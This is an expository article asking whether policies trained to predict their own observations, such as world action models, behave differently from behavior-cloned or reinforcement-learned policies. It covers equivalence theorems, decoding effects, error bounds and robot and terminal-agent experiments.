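# Do policies trained to predict their own observations behave differently from policies trained only to imitate actions?

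## What action imitators, joint models and reinforcement learners are trained to do

In machine learning, a policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability for each possible action based on what has happened so far. The actions may be a robot arm's movements or the commands a language model types into a computer. Many policies learn from recordings of a person or another model doing the task. These recordings include what the demonstrator did and what they saw afterwards. Behavior cloning, the common way to train on these recordings, teaches the network to predict only the actions. A growing number of systems also learn to predict the observations, and researchers disagree about whether this changes how a policy acts. Reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries the task itself and receives a reward for success, is the natural comparison for both approaches.

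### A trajectory at the command line

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript of a language agent working in a Linux terminal. A user has changed a personal website, switched back to the project's main branch, and can no longer find the changes. The agent types `git reflog`, which lists the project's recent positions. The list includes a saved set of changes, numbered 650dba4 and titled "Move to Stanford", that belongs to no branch. The agent types `git cherry-pick 650dba4` to copy those changes over, and the session gets stuck in a text viewer. After several failed attempts, the agent re-applies the changes by hand and commits them, and an automatic check marks the task as solved.

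Written out, a trajectory is the sequence

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T).$$

Here $x$ is the user's request, each $a_t$ is an action, and each $o_t$ is the observation that follows it. The history $h_t$ is everything before action $a_t$. When the agent chooses its second command, the history contains the user's request, the `git reflog` command and the list it returned. A policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ gives the probability of each possible next action given the history.

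At deployment the policy runs in a closed loop: its command goes to the terminal, the terminal responds, and both the command and the response become part of the next history. The probability of a whole trajectory for a given task is therefore a product of two kinds of factor,

$$P^{\pi}(\tau \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

of which the policy supplies one and the world the other. Training on recordings has no such loop. Every history comes from the demonstrator, and a poor prediction at one step leaves the next history untouched. In a live terminal, one odd command can produce a screen that appears nowhere in the recordings.

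### The three objectives

Behavior cloning minimizes the loss

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t),$$

averaged over the recordings, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The loss falls as the network gives more probability to what the demonstrator did. If the terminal record above served as a demonstration, the network would read the `git reflog` list as input and incur a loss for giving `git cherry-pick 650dba4` a low probability. It would incur none for failing to foresee the list. Such a policy is action-only in the sense that matters here, even though it reads every observation.

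A joint model does incur that further loss. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the network already produces a probability for the next one. A loss mask marks the positions that count in training. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the positions of action tokens and $\mathcal{O}$ those of observation tokens, with $n_{\text{act}}$ and $n_{\text{obs}}$ the number of each. Let $\ell_i$ be the loss at position $i$, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token recorded there. Zhang and colleagues train with

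$$L_\lambda(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in \mathcal{O}} \ell_i}{n_{\text{act}} + \lambda\, n_{\text{obs}}}.$$

The second sum is the observation loss, and $\lambda$ is its weight. At $\lambda = 0$, only behavior cloning remains. At $\lambda = 1$, a token of terminal output counts as much as a token of a command. The network must then also predict the list that `git reflog` prints. The list's layout is easy to predict, but the commit hash 650dba4 can't be inferred from the history.

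Behavior cloning and joint training can differ only in the mask. In this experiment, the recordings, starting model, input text and number of parameters all stay the same, and the change requires no extra pass through the network. The change is still large, because observations make up about 45% of the tokens in the training data and so carry close to half the weight at $\lambda = 1$. The denominator also grows with $\lambda$, so each action token counts for less than it does in behavior cloning.

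Reinforcement learning has no demonstrated action to copy. It maximizes the expected reward

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P^{\pi}}\left[R(\tau)\right],$$

where the trajectories come from the policy's own closed loop. In Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, the reward $R$ is 1 if a task's final tests pass and 0 otherwise. Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the policy sixteen times on the same task and compares the rewards. It then raises the probability of the action tokens in the better attempts and lowers it in the worse ones. If all sixteen fail, there is nothing to compare and the reward teaches nothing. That is a practical worry, since in one of their set-ups often fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded.

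In the lost-website task, another successful attempt recovered the changes with `git reset --hard`, a blunter command that overwrites the current files. Both attempts receive a reward of 1. Behavior cloning would instead reproduce each method about as often as the demonstrators used it.

| Part of the record | Behavior cloning | Joint model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | input only | input only | input only |
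| `git reflog` and later commands | predict | predict | make more or less likely, according to reward |
| The terminal's responses | input only | predict, with weight λ | input only |
| Result of the final check | unused | unused | supplies the reward |

These objectives can also be combined. Shrivastava and colleagues keep the reward for action tokens and add an observation loss, with weight 0.05, on the terminal output that the policy's own commands produced. Observation prediction can thus be added to both imitation and reinforcement learning. Some sequence models, such as the decision transformer, take a desired total reward as input and imitate the actions that went with it.

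In robotics, the observations are mostly camera images, and the joint models are called world action models (WAMs). *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trains one with $L = L_{\text{act}} + \lambda L_{\text{vid}}$. Both terms measure how well the network recovers clean data from noise, whereas a language model's loss would use token probabilities, but $\lambda$ still sets the weight on predicting observations. The usual alternatives are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which in their standard form are trained to predict only robot actions.

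Comparing a VLA with a WAM is a poor test of the observation loss because the two differ before robot training begins. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that a VLA starts from a network pretrained on images and text, while most WAMs start from one pretrained to generate video. Kadam and Parsa found few controlled comparisons with and without future prediction. Yuan and colleagues use a cleaner design as a control. They keep the architecture and the way of running it the same, and remove only the video term from training.

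### What a joint model's predictions do at deployment

The training loss leaves open what anyone does with the predictions afterwards. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, break such a model into four parts:

- the policy, which gives actions from the history;
- forward dynamics, which gives future observations from the history and the actions;
- inverse dynamics, which gives the actions that connect past observations to future ones;
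- visual planning, which gives future observations from the history and the instruction, with no action specified.

A single network can do all four jobs. *Unified World Models* (2025) describes a network whose job depends on which quantity the user supplies, which the network generates, and which the user replaces with pure noise to remove its information. Deployed systems use this flexibility in three ways.

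Some policies predict observations only during training. The observation loss shapes the network's weights, but the deployed system generates no observations. For example, the terminal agents of Zhang, Makhija and colleagues emit commands and wait for the real terminal's output. Fast-WAM likewise drops its video-generating branch and computes actions from the current image and the instruction. When deployed, such a policy has the same inputs and outputs as an action-only policy.

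**An imagined future feeds the action.** Here the system first generates a future observation, or generates it alongside the action, and the action depends on it. With $o$ for the current observation, $l$ for the instruction and $v$ for the imagined video, Yuan and colleagues write

$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\, p(a \mid o, l, v)\, dv.$$

A terminal agent built this way would write out a plausible next screen, such as one reporting a successful merge, and then produce the command that tends to go with it. It would generate one future at a time and would not score how good that future is.

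**Candidate actions compete.** The system proposes several actions, predicts what would follow each, scores the outcomes and executes the best. For an outcome $Y$ and a utility $r$, Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, formalizes the one-step case, which amounts to choosing

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(h, a, Y) \mid h, do(a)\,\right].$$

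The notation $do(a)$ means something outside the recorded process sets the action, so the action carries no evidence about hidden causes. Suppose the demonstrators ran `git reset --hard` only when they had a backup. The recordings would then show good outcomes after the command, but would provide little evidence about what happens when an agent runs it without a backup.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, runs one video-based robot model in two of these ways. As a direct policy, the model outputs an action and discards the predicted future. As a planner, it samples candidate actions, predicts the state each would lead to and that state's value, and executes the action with the highest predicted value. Demonstrations alone were not enough for planning because they show mostly successes, so the researchers also had to collect the policy's own attempts and train on their outcomes.

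Confusing these uses leads to wrong conclusions about cause. If a robot that imagines futures beats one that does not, the gain may come from the extra training signal or from the imagining, and Yuan and colleagues point out that most WAMs combine the two. Even the same network can act differently under two uses. In *Utility-WAM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the same trained weights with and without the imagined future. Average success changed by less than a point on each of two simulated benchmarks, up on one and down on the other. But on one task, pressing a stapler, success was 54 points lower with the imagined future, a gap that training can't explain because the weights were the same.

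These uses also fail in different ways. A policy that acts on an imagined future can choose badly if that future is wrong. Comparing candidate actions can fail because it requires predictions about actions that no demonstrator took, and because the scores may be inaccurate. A policy that generates no observations at deployment avoids both problems.

### What "behaves differently" can mean

Yu defines two policies as equivalent if they produce the same probabilities over complete trajectories in every environment under consideration. Equivalent policies therefore score the same on any measure of what happens, including success rates and safety statistics. Experiments seldom compare trajectory probabilities and mostly report how often a policy completes its task. A gap in success rates larger than chance would produce shows that two policies behave differently, but equal rates do not show that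 they behave the same, because policies can succeed equally often by different routes.

The difference between two policies can change in size or even direction depending on whether test conditions resemble those of training (*in distribution*) or depart from them (*out of distribution*), for instance because the camera or lighting has changed. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, compared matched pairs of robot policies that differed in whether the actions could draw on the generated future. Access to the future raised scores by about 15 points on a benchmark of altered scenes and lowered them by 2 to 4 points on one that resembled training. The two benchmarks also involve different robots and tasks, so the change of conditions may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

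Some differences appear only after further training. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues tested their smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, on 89 terminal tasks. After supervised training, the action-only version solved 4.5% of tasks on a single attempt and the joint version solved 4.4%. After both had the same reinforcement learning, which contained no observation loss, the action-only version solved 5.6% and the joint version 7.2%. With a model twice the size, the joint version remained slightly behind on single attempts and pulled ahead only when it had several attempts.

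### Four views

Four positions on the question recur in the literature. The first is that action-only and joint training lead to the same behavior, because with enough data and a capable enough network both recover the demonstrator's action probabilities for each history. Yu proves a version of this. The second is that learning to predict observations teaches a network how actions change the world, so the resulting policy works better with unfamiliar objects and settings. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports this view from a survey of robot models. The third is a concern that a model of recorded behavior can fall into self-delusion, treating an action it chose itself as evidence about the world, as if a better-informed demonstrator had chosen it. The fourth, which Yu also defends, is that the important difference is between policies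 that reproduce recorded behavior and policies that compare the consequences of different actions before choosing one, and that predicting observations does not by itself make a policy different.

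## The case that both kinds of policy learn the same behavior

Recordings of a demonstrator determine how often each action followed each history. A network trained to predict only actions estimates these frequencies, and one trained to predict observations as well estimates the same frequencies along with those of the observations. Yu formalizes this reasoning in two theorems. The first states that any policy that imagines a future and then acts matches some policy that acts directly. The second states that, with unlimited data and exact training, both kinds of training produce the same policy.

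### A player, two directions and a door

Suppose a player in a simple game can go left or right. Going left opens a door 90% of the time, and going right opens it 20% of the time. In the recordings the player goes left 70% of the time, and nothing in the history hints at the choice in advance. Multiplying these numbers gives the share of recordings in which each action went with each outcome:

| | Door opens | Door stays shut | Total |
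|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Right | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

Behavior cloning learns the right-hand column, so it goes left with probability 0.70. A joint model that imagines the future first begins with the bottom row and imagines an open door with probability 0.69. It then picks an action that goes with what it imagined. Among recordings where the door opened, the player had gone left in 0.63/0.69 = 0.913 of them. Where the door stayed shut, the figure is 0.07/0.31 = 0.226. The overall chance of going left is

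$$0.69 \times 0.913 + 0.31 \times 0.226 = 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70.$$

Sampling the door's state first does not change the result, because the model divides by 0.69 to calculate the probability of the right action given an open door, then multiplies by 0.69 when it samples the door as open.

### From an imagined future to a direct policy

Yu's first theorem, which he calls flattening, needs no assumption about training. Take any controller with two parts: a predictor $f(y \mid h)$ that draws a future $y$ given the history, and an inverse model $g(a \mid h, y)$ that draws an action given the history and that future. Average over the futures it might have drawn:

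$$\pi_{\text{avg}}(a \mid h) = \int f(y \mid h)\, g(a \mid h, y)\, dy.$$

The result is an ordinary policy, since it gives each action a probability and the probabilities sum to one. If the two-part controller and $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ start from the same history, both choose any given action with the same probability. The world's response depends on the action, not on what the controller imagined, so each possible next history is also equally likely under both. Repeating this argument for each step of the episode shows that every complete trajectory has the same probability under both. This holds in every environment with the same inputs and outputs, including those that no recording covers.

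The converse is easy to show. A direct policy becomes a two-part controller if the predictor always outputs the same blank frame and the inverse model doesn't use it. Each design can therefore produce any behavior the other can, provided the networks are large enough. The theorem also covers robots that output several movements at once alongside a short predicted clip, as well as instructions, which count as part of the history.

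Flattening guarantees only that a matching direct policy exists. Behavior cloning might still find a different one.

### Why both losses have the same best policy

The second theorem closes that gap by asking where each loss reaches its minimum. With unlimited recordings, the behavior cloning loss splits into two terms:

$$L_{\text{BC}} = H(a \mid h) + \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(a \mid h)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid h)\big)\right].$$

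Here $p$ stands for the true frequencies in the demonstrations. The entropy $H(a \mid h)$ measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, and training cannot reduce it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a penalty for wrong probabilities that reaches zero only when $\pi$ matches $p$. For the door player, the lowest possible loss is 0.88 bits per decision, and the policy reaches it only by going left exactly 70% of the time.

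The loss of the two-part model splits in the same way. Its floor is $H(y \mid h) + H(a \mid h, y)$, which for the door comes to 0.89 + 0.53 = 1.43 bits (the parts are rounded), and above the floor are two penalties, one for each part. At the minimum both parts match the true frequencies, and averaging over futures gives

$$\int p(y \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, y)\, dy = p(a \mid h).$$

The joint model has a higher loss because it must predict the door as well. The best action probabilities are the same.

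The terminal agents of the previous section do not generate a predicted screen before acting, so they are direct policies and only the second theorem matters for them. Their observation loss applies to different positions in the sequence from their action loss. A network with enough capacity can make the best prediction at every position, so changing the weight $\lambda$ does not change the best action probabilities. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the related point that behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss already fits complete trajectories. A trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The policy does not affect the transition probabilities, so the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable is also the one that best predicts their actions.

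Earlier in 2026, Morin, Byeon and colleagues had reached the same result as Yu. In *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, they proved that behavior cloning and a video model paired with an inverse model both recover the demonstrator's policy, given infinite labeled data and enough capacity.

### When the decoding rule changes the behavior

The equality depends on sampling futures in proportion to their probability, which many systems don't do. If the door model always picks the most likely future, it always predicts an open door and goes left with probability 0.913, even though its training and weights are unchanged.

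The rule favors whatever was common in the recordings. In the example, this makes the door open more often, which can look like a preference for open doors. If the player had gone left only 40% of the time, the most likely future would be a shut door. An ideal reinforcement learner rewarded for opening the door would go left every time in both cases.

| | Player goes left 70% | | Player goes left 40% | |
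|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | **Left** | **Door opens** | **Left** | **Door opens** |
| Behavior cloning, or joint model that samples futures | 70% | 69% | 40% | 48% |
| Joint model that takes the likeliest future | 91% | 84% | 8% | 25% |
| Reinforcement learner with a reward for opening the door | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

Action-only policies can change in the same way. A cloned policy that always takes its most likely action would go left every time for the first player and never for the second. A fair comparison therefore has to use the same decoding rules for both kinds of policy, as well as matching their training.

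Such rules are ordinary, as an early joint model illustrates. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (Janner, Li and Levine, 2021) introduces the Trajectory Transformer, which learns to predict states, actions and rewards. To imitate, it uses beam search, which extends several probable sequences at a time and returns the most probable one it finds. Janner and colleagues point out that the method is behavior cloning if the search stops at the end of the action. If the search continues to later steps, it favors actions that begin a probable trajectory.

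Robots' actions are continuous, so the two policies can move differently even when their average actions are the same. If left is −1, right is +1, and each network outputs an average action, a direct policy outputs −0.4 every time. A joint model that samples a future and then outputs the average action for that future gives −0.83 or +0.55. The long-run average is −0.4 for both, as Yu notes for the general case, but neither policy moves like the player, who only chose −1 or +1.

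The equality also fails if the sampling temperature is changed, or if the system generates several futures and keeps the one that a checker scores highest. Flattening still applies to all of these systems, so each behaves like some direct policy, but not the one that behavior cloning would learn.

### What else the proof needs

Because the result is a theorem, an experiment that finds a difference between the two kinds of policy must have failed to meet at least one of the theorem's conditions. The list of conditions can therefore help identify what caused the difference.

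- Both learners need recordings of the same behavior, with no extra experiments by either. A robot model that has also seen millions of internet videos may win because of the videos.
- Both policies need the same history when they act. An extra camera, a longer memory or a more detailed instruction gives one of them information that the other lacks, and no training loss can make up for it.
- Both networks need enough capacity to represent the true probabilities. Morin and colleagues trained very small networks to solve mazes. A linear classifier could learn to infer the move from two successive positions, because the difference between the positions reveals the move. The same kind of classifier never fully learned which move to make from the current position alone. Given a perfect forecast of the next position, the first classifier imitated the expert flawlessly, and the direct policy could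 not.
- Training has to find the exact minimum on unlimited data. Real training stops early on a finite dataset, and a large observation loss can pull a network with limited capacity away from predicting actions.
- To match the demonstrator as well as each other, the learners need a record of everything the demonstrator used to decide.

Yu illustrates the last condition with a coin that only the demonstrator can see. The coin decides which of two doors is unlocked, and the demonstrator always picks the unlocked one. The recordings show left and right equally often, and every attempt succeeds. A cloned policy and a joint model both learn the same first step, which is to choose a door at random, so each picks the locked door half the time. But no recording shows an attempt to open a locked door, so the training data doesn't determine what either does next, and their behavior may differ from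 then on. The worry about self-delusion starts from this kind of missing information.

### Small errors over many steps

Exact training never happens, so Yu also bounds the difference between two imperfect policies. He uses the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. Suppose the joint model's future predictor is off by at most $\varepsilon_F$ in this measure, its inverse model by $\varepsilon_I$ on average over the true futures, and the cloned policy by $\varepsilon_A$. At any one step the two policies then differ by at most $\varepsilon = \varepsilon_F + \varepsilon_I + \varepsilon_A$, and over $T$ steps their trajectories differ by at most

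$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^T.$$

To see why, we can run the two policies side by side with shared random numbers. While their histories agree, we can arrange the random numbers so that both policies take the same action with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. The same action then gets the same response, so the two runs stay identical for all $T$ steps with probability at least $(1 - \varepsilon)^T$.

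With $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the limit is 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.87 after 100. Two policies that look nearly identical at each step could therefore have success rates 87 percentage points apart after 100 steps. To guarantee a gap below 5 points over the same 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.0005.

These are worst cases. Reaching them takes a task in which a single odd action decides the outcome, such as walking along a ledge, whereas a robot that fumbles a cup can often try again. Foster and colleagues also found that errors need not pile up with the length of a task. For behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss, they bound the distance between the learned and demonstrated trajectories by

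$$D_{\text{H}}^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_{\text{H}}$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, $n$ is the number of recorded trajectories, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The length of the task does not appear. The result requires that the demonstrator's policy be among the candidates, and the number of candidates stays fixed only if the same network acts at every step, as is usual. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow with longer episodes once rewards were put on a common scale.

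Yu's bound has two weaknesses in practice. The per-step error must be small at every history either policy might reach, but a training loss measures it only on the demonstrator's histories. Also, for video, $\varepsilon_F$ can be close to 1 even when the forecast is good enough to act on, because a slightly wrong texture counts as much as a wrong door. The bound then allows any difference between the two policies. So the approximate theorem gives little assurance that a real video-based robot model will act like a cloned policy.

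### Leaving observations out before there was a theorem

Well before Yu's paper, some prominent systems were trained on actions alone, for practical reasons. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that reads desired rewards, states and actions but is trained to predict only the actions. Chen and colleagues also tried training it to predict the other inputs, but "did not find predicting the states or returns-to-go to improve performance" (a return-to-go is the reward still to be collected). They gave no numbers for this result and called predicting these inputs an interesting subject for later study. In their conclusion, they suggested modeling how states change as a future direction.

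Reed, Żołna and colleagues made a similar choice on a larger scale with Gato, a DeepMind network with 1.2 billion parameters. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes how they trained it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, robot block-stacking and conversation. Their loss covers text and recorded actions but excludes images and other non-text observations such as joint angles, though they thought that predicting these might be worth exploring. Gato passed half of the expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks, so a policy can become broadly competent without an observation loss. They trained no version with one, so Gato's results don't show whether it would have helped. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) describes an intermediate approach, with a loss on returns, actions and rewards.

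Later researchers restored observation prediction. *Multi-Objective Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds state and return prediction to the decision transformer. The researchers hoped that more varied targets would lead to more distinct internal representations. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (2024) tests different weights on observation prediction, a test that Gato lacked. Its loss is $\kappa L_{\text{obs}} + (1 - \kappa) L_{\text{act}}$, and on a selection of tasks the best results came at $\kappa = 0.005$, with a score of 99.1%. Observation prediction helped on those tasks, but only at the right weight. The weight would make no difference at the exact optimum of Yu's theorem, so this network was evidently some way from it.

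This history is weak evidence that the two kinds of training are equivalent. It consists of one remark without figures and one design choice that wasn't compared with an alternative, and the later test found a benefit.

### Limited data, unfamiliar conditions and later training

Yu accepts that predicting the future may make learning easier. In the door example, the player's choice has 0.88 bits of uncertainty before the outcome is known and 0.53 bits after, so a network that sees the outcome during training has less uncertainty to resolve. When the network acts, though, it has to guess the outcome, and a bad guess can hurt its performance more than seeing the outcome in training helped.

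Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, work out that forecasting helps roughly when the error it introduces is smaller than the uncertainty about the action that knowing the future removes. They tested this by training the forecaster and the inverse model on the same recordings of human players. Both methods have the same ideal policy, but predictive inverse dynamics got close to it with far fewer recordings. On four two-dimensional navigation tasks, behavior cloning needed on average three times as many demonstrations to do equally well, and up to five times as many. In the video game *Bleeding Edge*, on a 36-second route with 11 milestones, it needed 66% more demonstrations to reach an 80% success rate.

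Morin and colleagues trained one network to control a robot either by outputting an action directly or by imagining a future and then inferring the action. It had action labels for about 5% of the available demonstrations: ten on a task of pushing a T-shaped block, and two for each of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Imagining first worked at least as well as acting directly. If the network had learned the true joint probabilities, both routes would have given the same action probabilities. Where imagining first worked better, this suggests that the network had learned the link from futures to actions better than the direct link from history to action.

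More data would shrink differences of this kind, but not necessarily differences in unfamiliar conditions, because the theorem determines the action probabilities only at histories that occur in the demonstrations. Two networks can give the same probabilities at all of those histories and still act differently when a door is a new color or a handle is in a new place. Their behavior there depends on how their training generalizes, and an observation loss may well change that. Experiments with matched data and models are needed to tell whether the change is an improvement.

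Two policies that behave the same after imitation can also diverge during later training. They can have equal action probabilities but different weights, so a single reinforcement learning update can shift the probabilities differently in each. The smaller terminal agent of the previous section fits this pattern, since its joint version did better only after reinforcement learning. The theorem applies to policies at the end of imitation, and many agents are now trained further.

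## The case that predicting observations teaches a better policy

Robots are always trained on limited recordings, and their owners want them to work in kitchens those recordings don't show. The equivalence theorems don't settle whether predicting observations helps in that situation, but the builders of world action models expect it to. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue this in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, which presents DreamZero, an NVIDIA robot model built on a video generator with 14 billion parameters. They say that a vision-language-action model learns from captioned images what an instruction refers to. It can move a can of cola to a picture of Taylor Swift because its pretraining covers Swift and its robot data cover moving things. But it can't untie a shoelace if no demonstration included that motion, since still images contain little about how laces move when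 someone pulls them. A video generator has trained on many such motions, so it mainly needs to learn which motor commands produce them.

This argument makes two claims. The first is that a model pretrained to generate video is a better starting point than one pretrained on images and text. The second is that including observation prediction in the robot training objective improves the policy's actions.

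### More to learn from each recording

A recording contains far more observation data than action data. For a robot with three cameras, *Cosmos Policy* divides each training example into eleven slots. Five hold a blank placeholder and the current state, and the network must fill in the other six when it trains as a policy: the next actions, the robot's later joint positions, three later camera images and an estimate of eventual success.

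Radosavovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this argument in *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*. They expected a network that predicts "more bits of information" to acquire a richer model of the world, and tested the idea on Digit, a humanoid robot whose observations were sensor readings, not images. In simulation, they told the robot to walk at a certain speed and turning rate for ten seconds, then measured its average distance from the commanded path. The error was 0.335 for a network trained to predict only actions and 0.305 for one that also predicted observations.

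That is a 9% reduction, and Radosavovic and colleagues report no margin of error for it. The gain is larger than the effect of at least one incidental design choice, since changing how they packed observations and actions into tokens changed the error by 0.011. The gain also depended on how the network used its predictions. The deployed robot normally discarded them and waited for the real sensor readings. A variant that had to predict the next reading and then choose an action from that prediction had an error of 0.338, compared with 0.299 for the matching version that did not.

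In the same study, the imitator followed commands more accurately than the reinforcement learning policy that had produced all the recordings with actions. This may be partly because the imitator had also trained on recordings from other sources.

Much of the information in a camera image concerns textures and shadows, so adding prediction targets is not always useful. In *JEPA Policy*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a network to predict a compressed representation of the later image. They argue that this encourages the network to keep information about object positions, contact and task progress, which action labels do not explicitly require. A known risk of this method is that the network could give every image the same representation, which would make its predictions accurate but useless. The action loss discourages this because the network has to distinguish between scenes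 to choose the right action in each.

Across nine simulated tasks, Xu and colleagues' joint model had a higher average success rate than an action-only baseline that also refines its output in two passes. The ranking was the same in 630 trials on a physical robot. They trained everything from scratch, so pretraining on internet video can't explain the gain. In control experiments, adding a prediction output alone was not enough. They attribute the gain to letting action and future tokens interact throughout a shared network.

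### Recordings without actions

A video of a person folding a shirt contains no motor commands, so behavior cloning has nothing to copy from it. A model that predicts both observations and actions can still train on the observations. Radosavovic and colleagues put a placeholder wherever an action was missing and left those positions out of the loss. This let them add motion-capture recordings, YouTube videos of people, and recordings from a second robot controller, which reduced the tracking error. The trained robot could also walk backward, although the recordings with actions contained only forward walking. The second controller's recordings included backward commands, so the robot may have learned the movement from observations alone.

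Ye and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DreamZero. They recorded videos of nine tasks missing from its training data, performed either by a different robot (20 minutes of video) or by people (12 minutes), and trained it on the videos without any actions. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 55.4% with the robot videos and to 54.3% with the human ones. The standard errors are between 8 and 10 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The videos showed the same tasks as the test, so this is evidence that a robot can learn a task by watching it, but not that it can work out a task it hasn't seen.

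Action-only training can also use such videos if their actions are labeled first. Morin and colleagues describe a method that trains an inverse dynamics model on a small set of recordings with actions, then uses it to label the videos. An ordinary policy then learns to imitate the labeled actions. They prove that with unlimited video and large enough networks, this gives the same policy as generating a future and inferring the action from it. Learning from video is therefore a practical advantage of joint models, but it isn't exclusive to them.

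### Working back from the result to the action

Inferring an action is often easier once its result is known. Conditional mutual information measures how much the result helps:

$$I(a_t; o_t \mid h_t) = H(a_t \mid h_t) - H(a_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

This is the average drop in uncertainty about the action when someone who knows the history also learns the observation that followed, and it is never negative. In the previous section's example of a player opening a door, it is 0.88 − 0.53 = 0.35 bits.

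Morin and colleagues give an example where the result reveals the action completely. An agent crosses an empty 20-by-20 grid from the top left to the bottom right. Going right and going down are equally good, so the demonstrator picks between them at random. With even odds, each move away from the edges has one bit of uncertainty. The next position removes that uncertainty, so the mutual information between the move and the next position is 1 bit. If the agent stayed put one time in five whatever it tried, the next position would reveal the move only in the other four cases, and the mutual information would be 0.8 bits. In the actual experiment, which had no such slips, behavior cloning earned less reward from small datasets as the demonstrator became more random, while a policy trained with inverse dynamics lost much less.

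Inverse dynamics can also be simpler to learn than the demonstrator's policy. The demonstrator's move from a given square depends on its goal, but the move that connects two neighboring squares is the same for every goal. In tests on 16 simple video games, Morin and colleagues found a larger advantage in games where the character moves only when the player moves it than in games with momentum, gravity or moving platforms.

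At deployment the result is only a forecast. Schäfer and colleagues state their condition for a useful forecast more precisely for networks that output a single action and train on squared error. Knowing the true future lowers the expected error by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{h}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{o \mid h}\big(\mathbb{E}[a \mid h, o]\big)\right],$$

which is how much the average action varies from one possible future to another. In the grid, with right as +1 and down as −1, Δ is 1 away from the edges. It is 0 if the future gives no clue to the action. For trained networks, the difference in error becomes

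$$\Delta + \delta + \beta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the cloned policy's variance minus the inverse model's, where variance is how much a network's output changes from one training dataset to another. The term $\beta$ is the same difference for squared bias, where bias is systematic error. Inaccurate forecasts increase the inverse model's bias, which tends to make $\beta$ negative.

Predictive inverse dynamics then needs no more demonstrations than behavior cloning if its squared bias exceeds that of the cloned policy by at most Δ. The proof also assumes large datasets, error inversely proportional to the number of samples, and biases that hardly change with the quantity the network is estimating. In the ICML version, Schäfer and colleagues add that forecasting introduces extra variance as well as bias. Additional videos without actions can improve the forecaster, and demonstrations of other tasks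 can improve the inverse model.

The forecasters in these experiments were crude. In the navigation tasks, the forecaster looked up the most similar recorded state and returned the one that came next. In *Bleeding Edge*, it replayed a single recorded demonstration according to the clock. The replay gave the policy a route and the elapsed time, whereas the cloned policy had only three frames from about a second of play. The savings in demonstrations are therefore good evidence that having a target helps, but weak evidence that a learned model of physics does.

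Another result from Schäfer and colleagues doesn't fit the variance explanation well. They repeated the navigation tests with demonstrations from a planner that always takes the same action in the same state. That makes Δ zero, yet the advantage over behavior cloning grew. They point to the more accurate forecasts, but accurate forecasts only reduce a penalty, so with Δ at zero the advantage must have another source. The simplicity of inverse dynamics, which Morin and colleagues emphasize, is a plausible one.

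### How world action models are built

The simplest design generates video first, then infers the actions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, give the example of mimic-video, which adds a separate inverse dynamics model to a pretrained video generator. They warn that training this added model from scratch takes extra resources and can disrupt what the generator has learned.

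*Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026) introduces LingBot-VA, a model that alternates video and action tokens in one sequence. The model predicts the next stretch of video, infers the actions from it, and continues the sequence with real camera images as they arrive. The paper reports that 50 demonstrations were enough to adapt it to challenging real-world tasks.

DreamZero and Cosmos Policy generate video and actions at the same time, by removing noise from both. DreamZero's training method is called flow matching. Let $x$ be the recorded video and actions, written as one long list of numbers, and let $z$ be random noise of the same length. For a random $s$ between 0 and 1, the network receives the mixture

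$$x_s = s\,x + (1-s)\,z$$

and learns to output the direction from noise to data, with the loss

$$\left\| u_\theta(x_s, s, h) - (x - z) \right\|^2.$$

To act, the system starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps until it has a short video and the matching actions. Ye and colleagues train one network for both video prediction and inverse dynamics because they expect this to make the video and actions match better.

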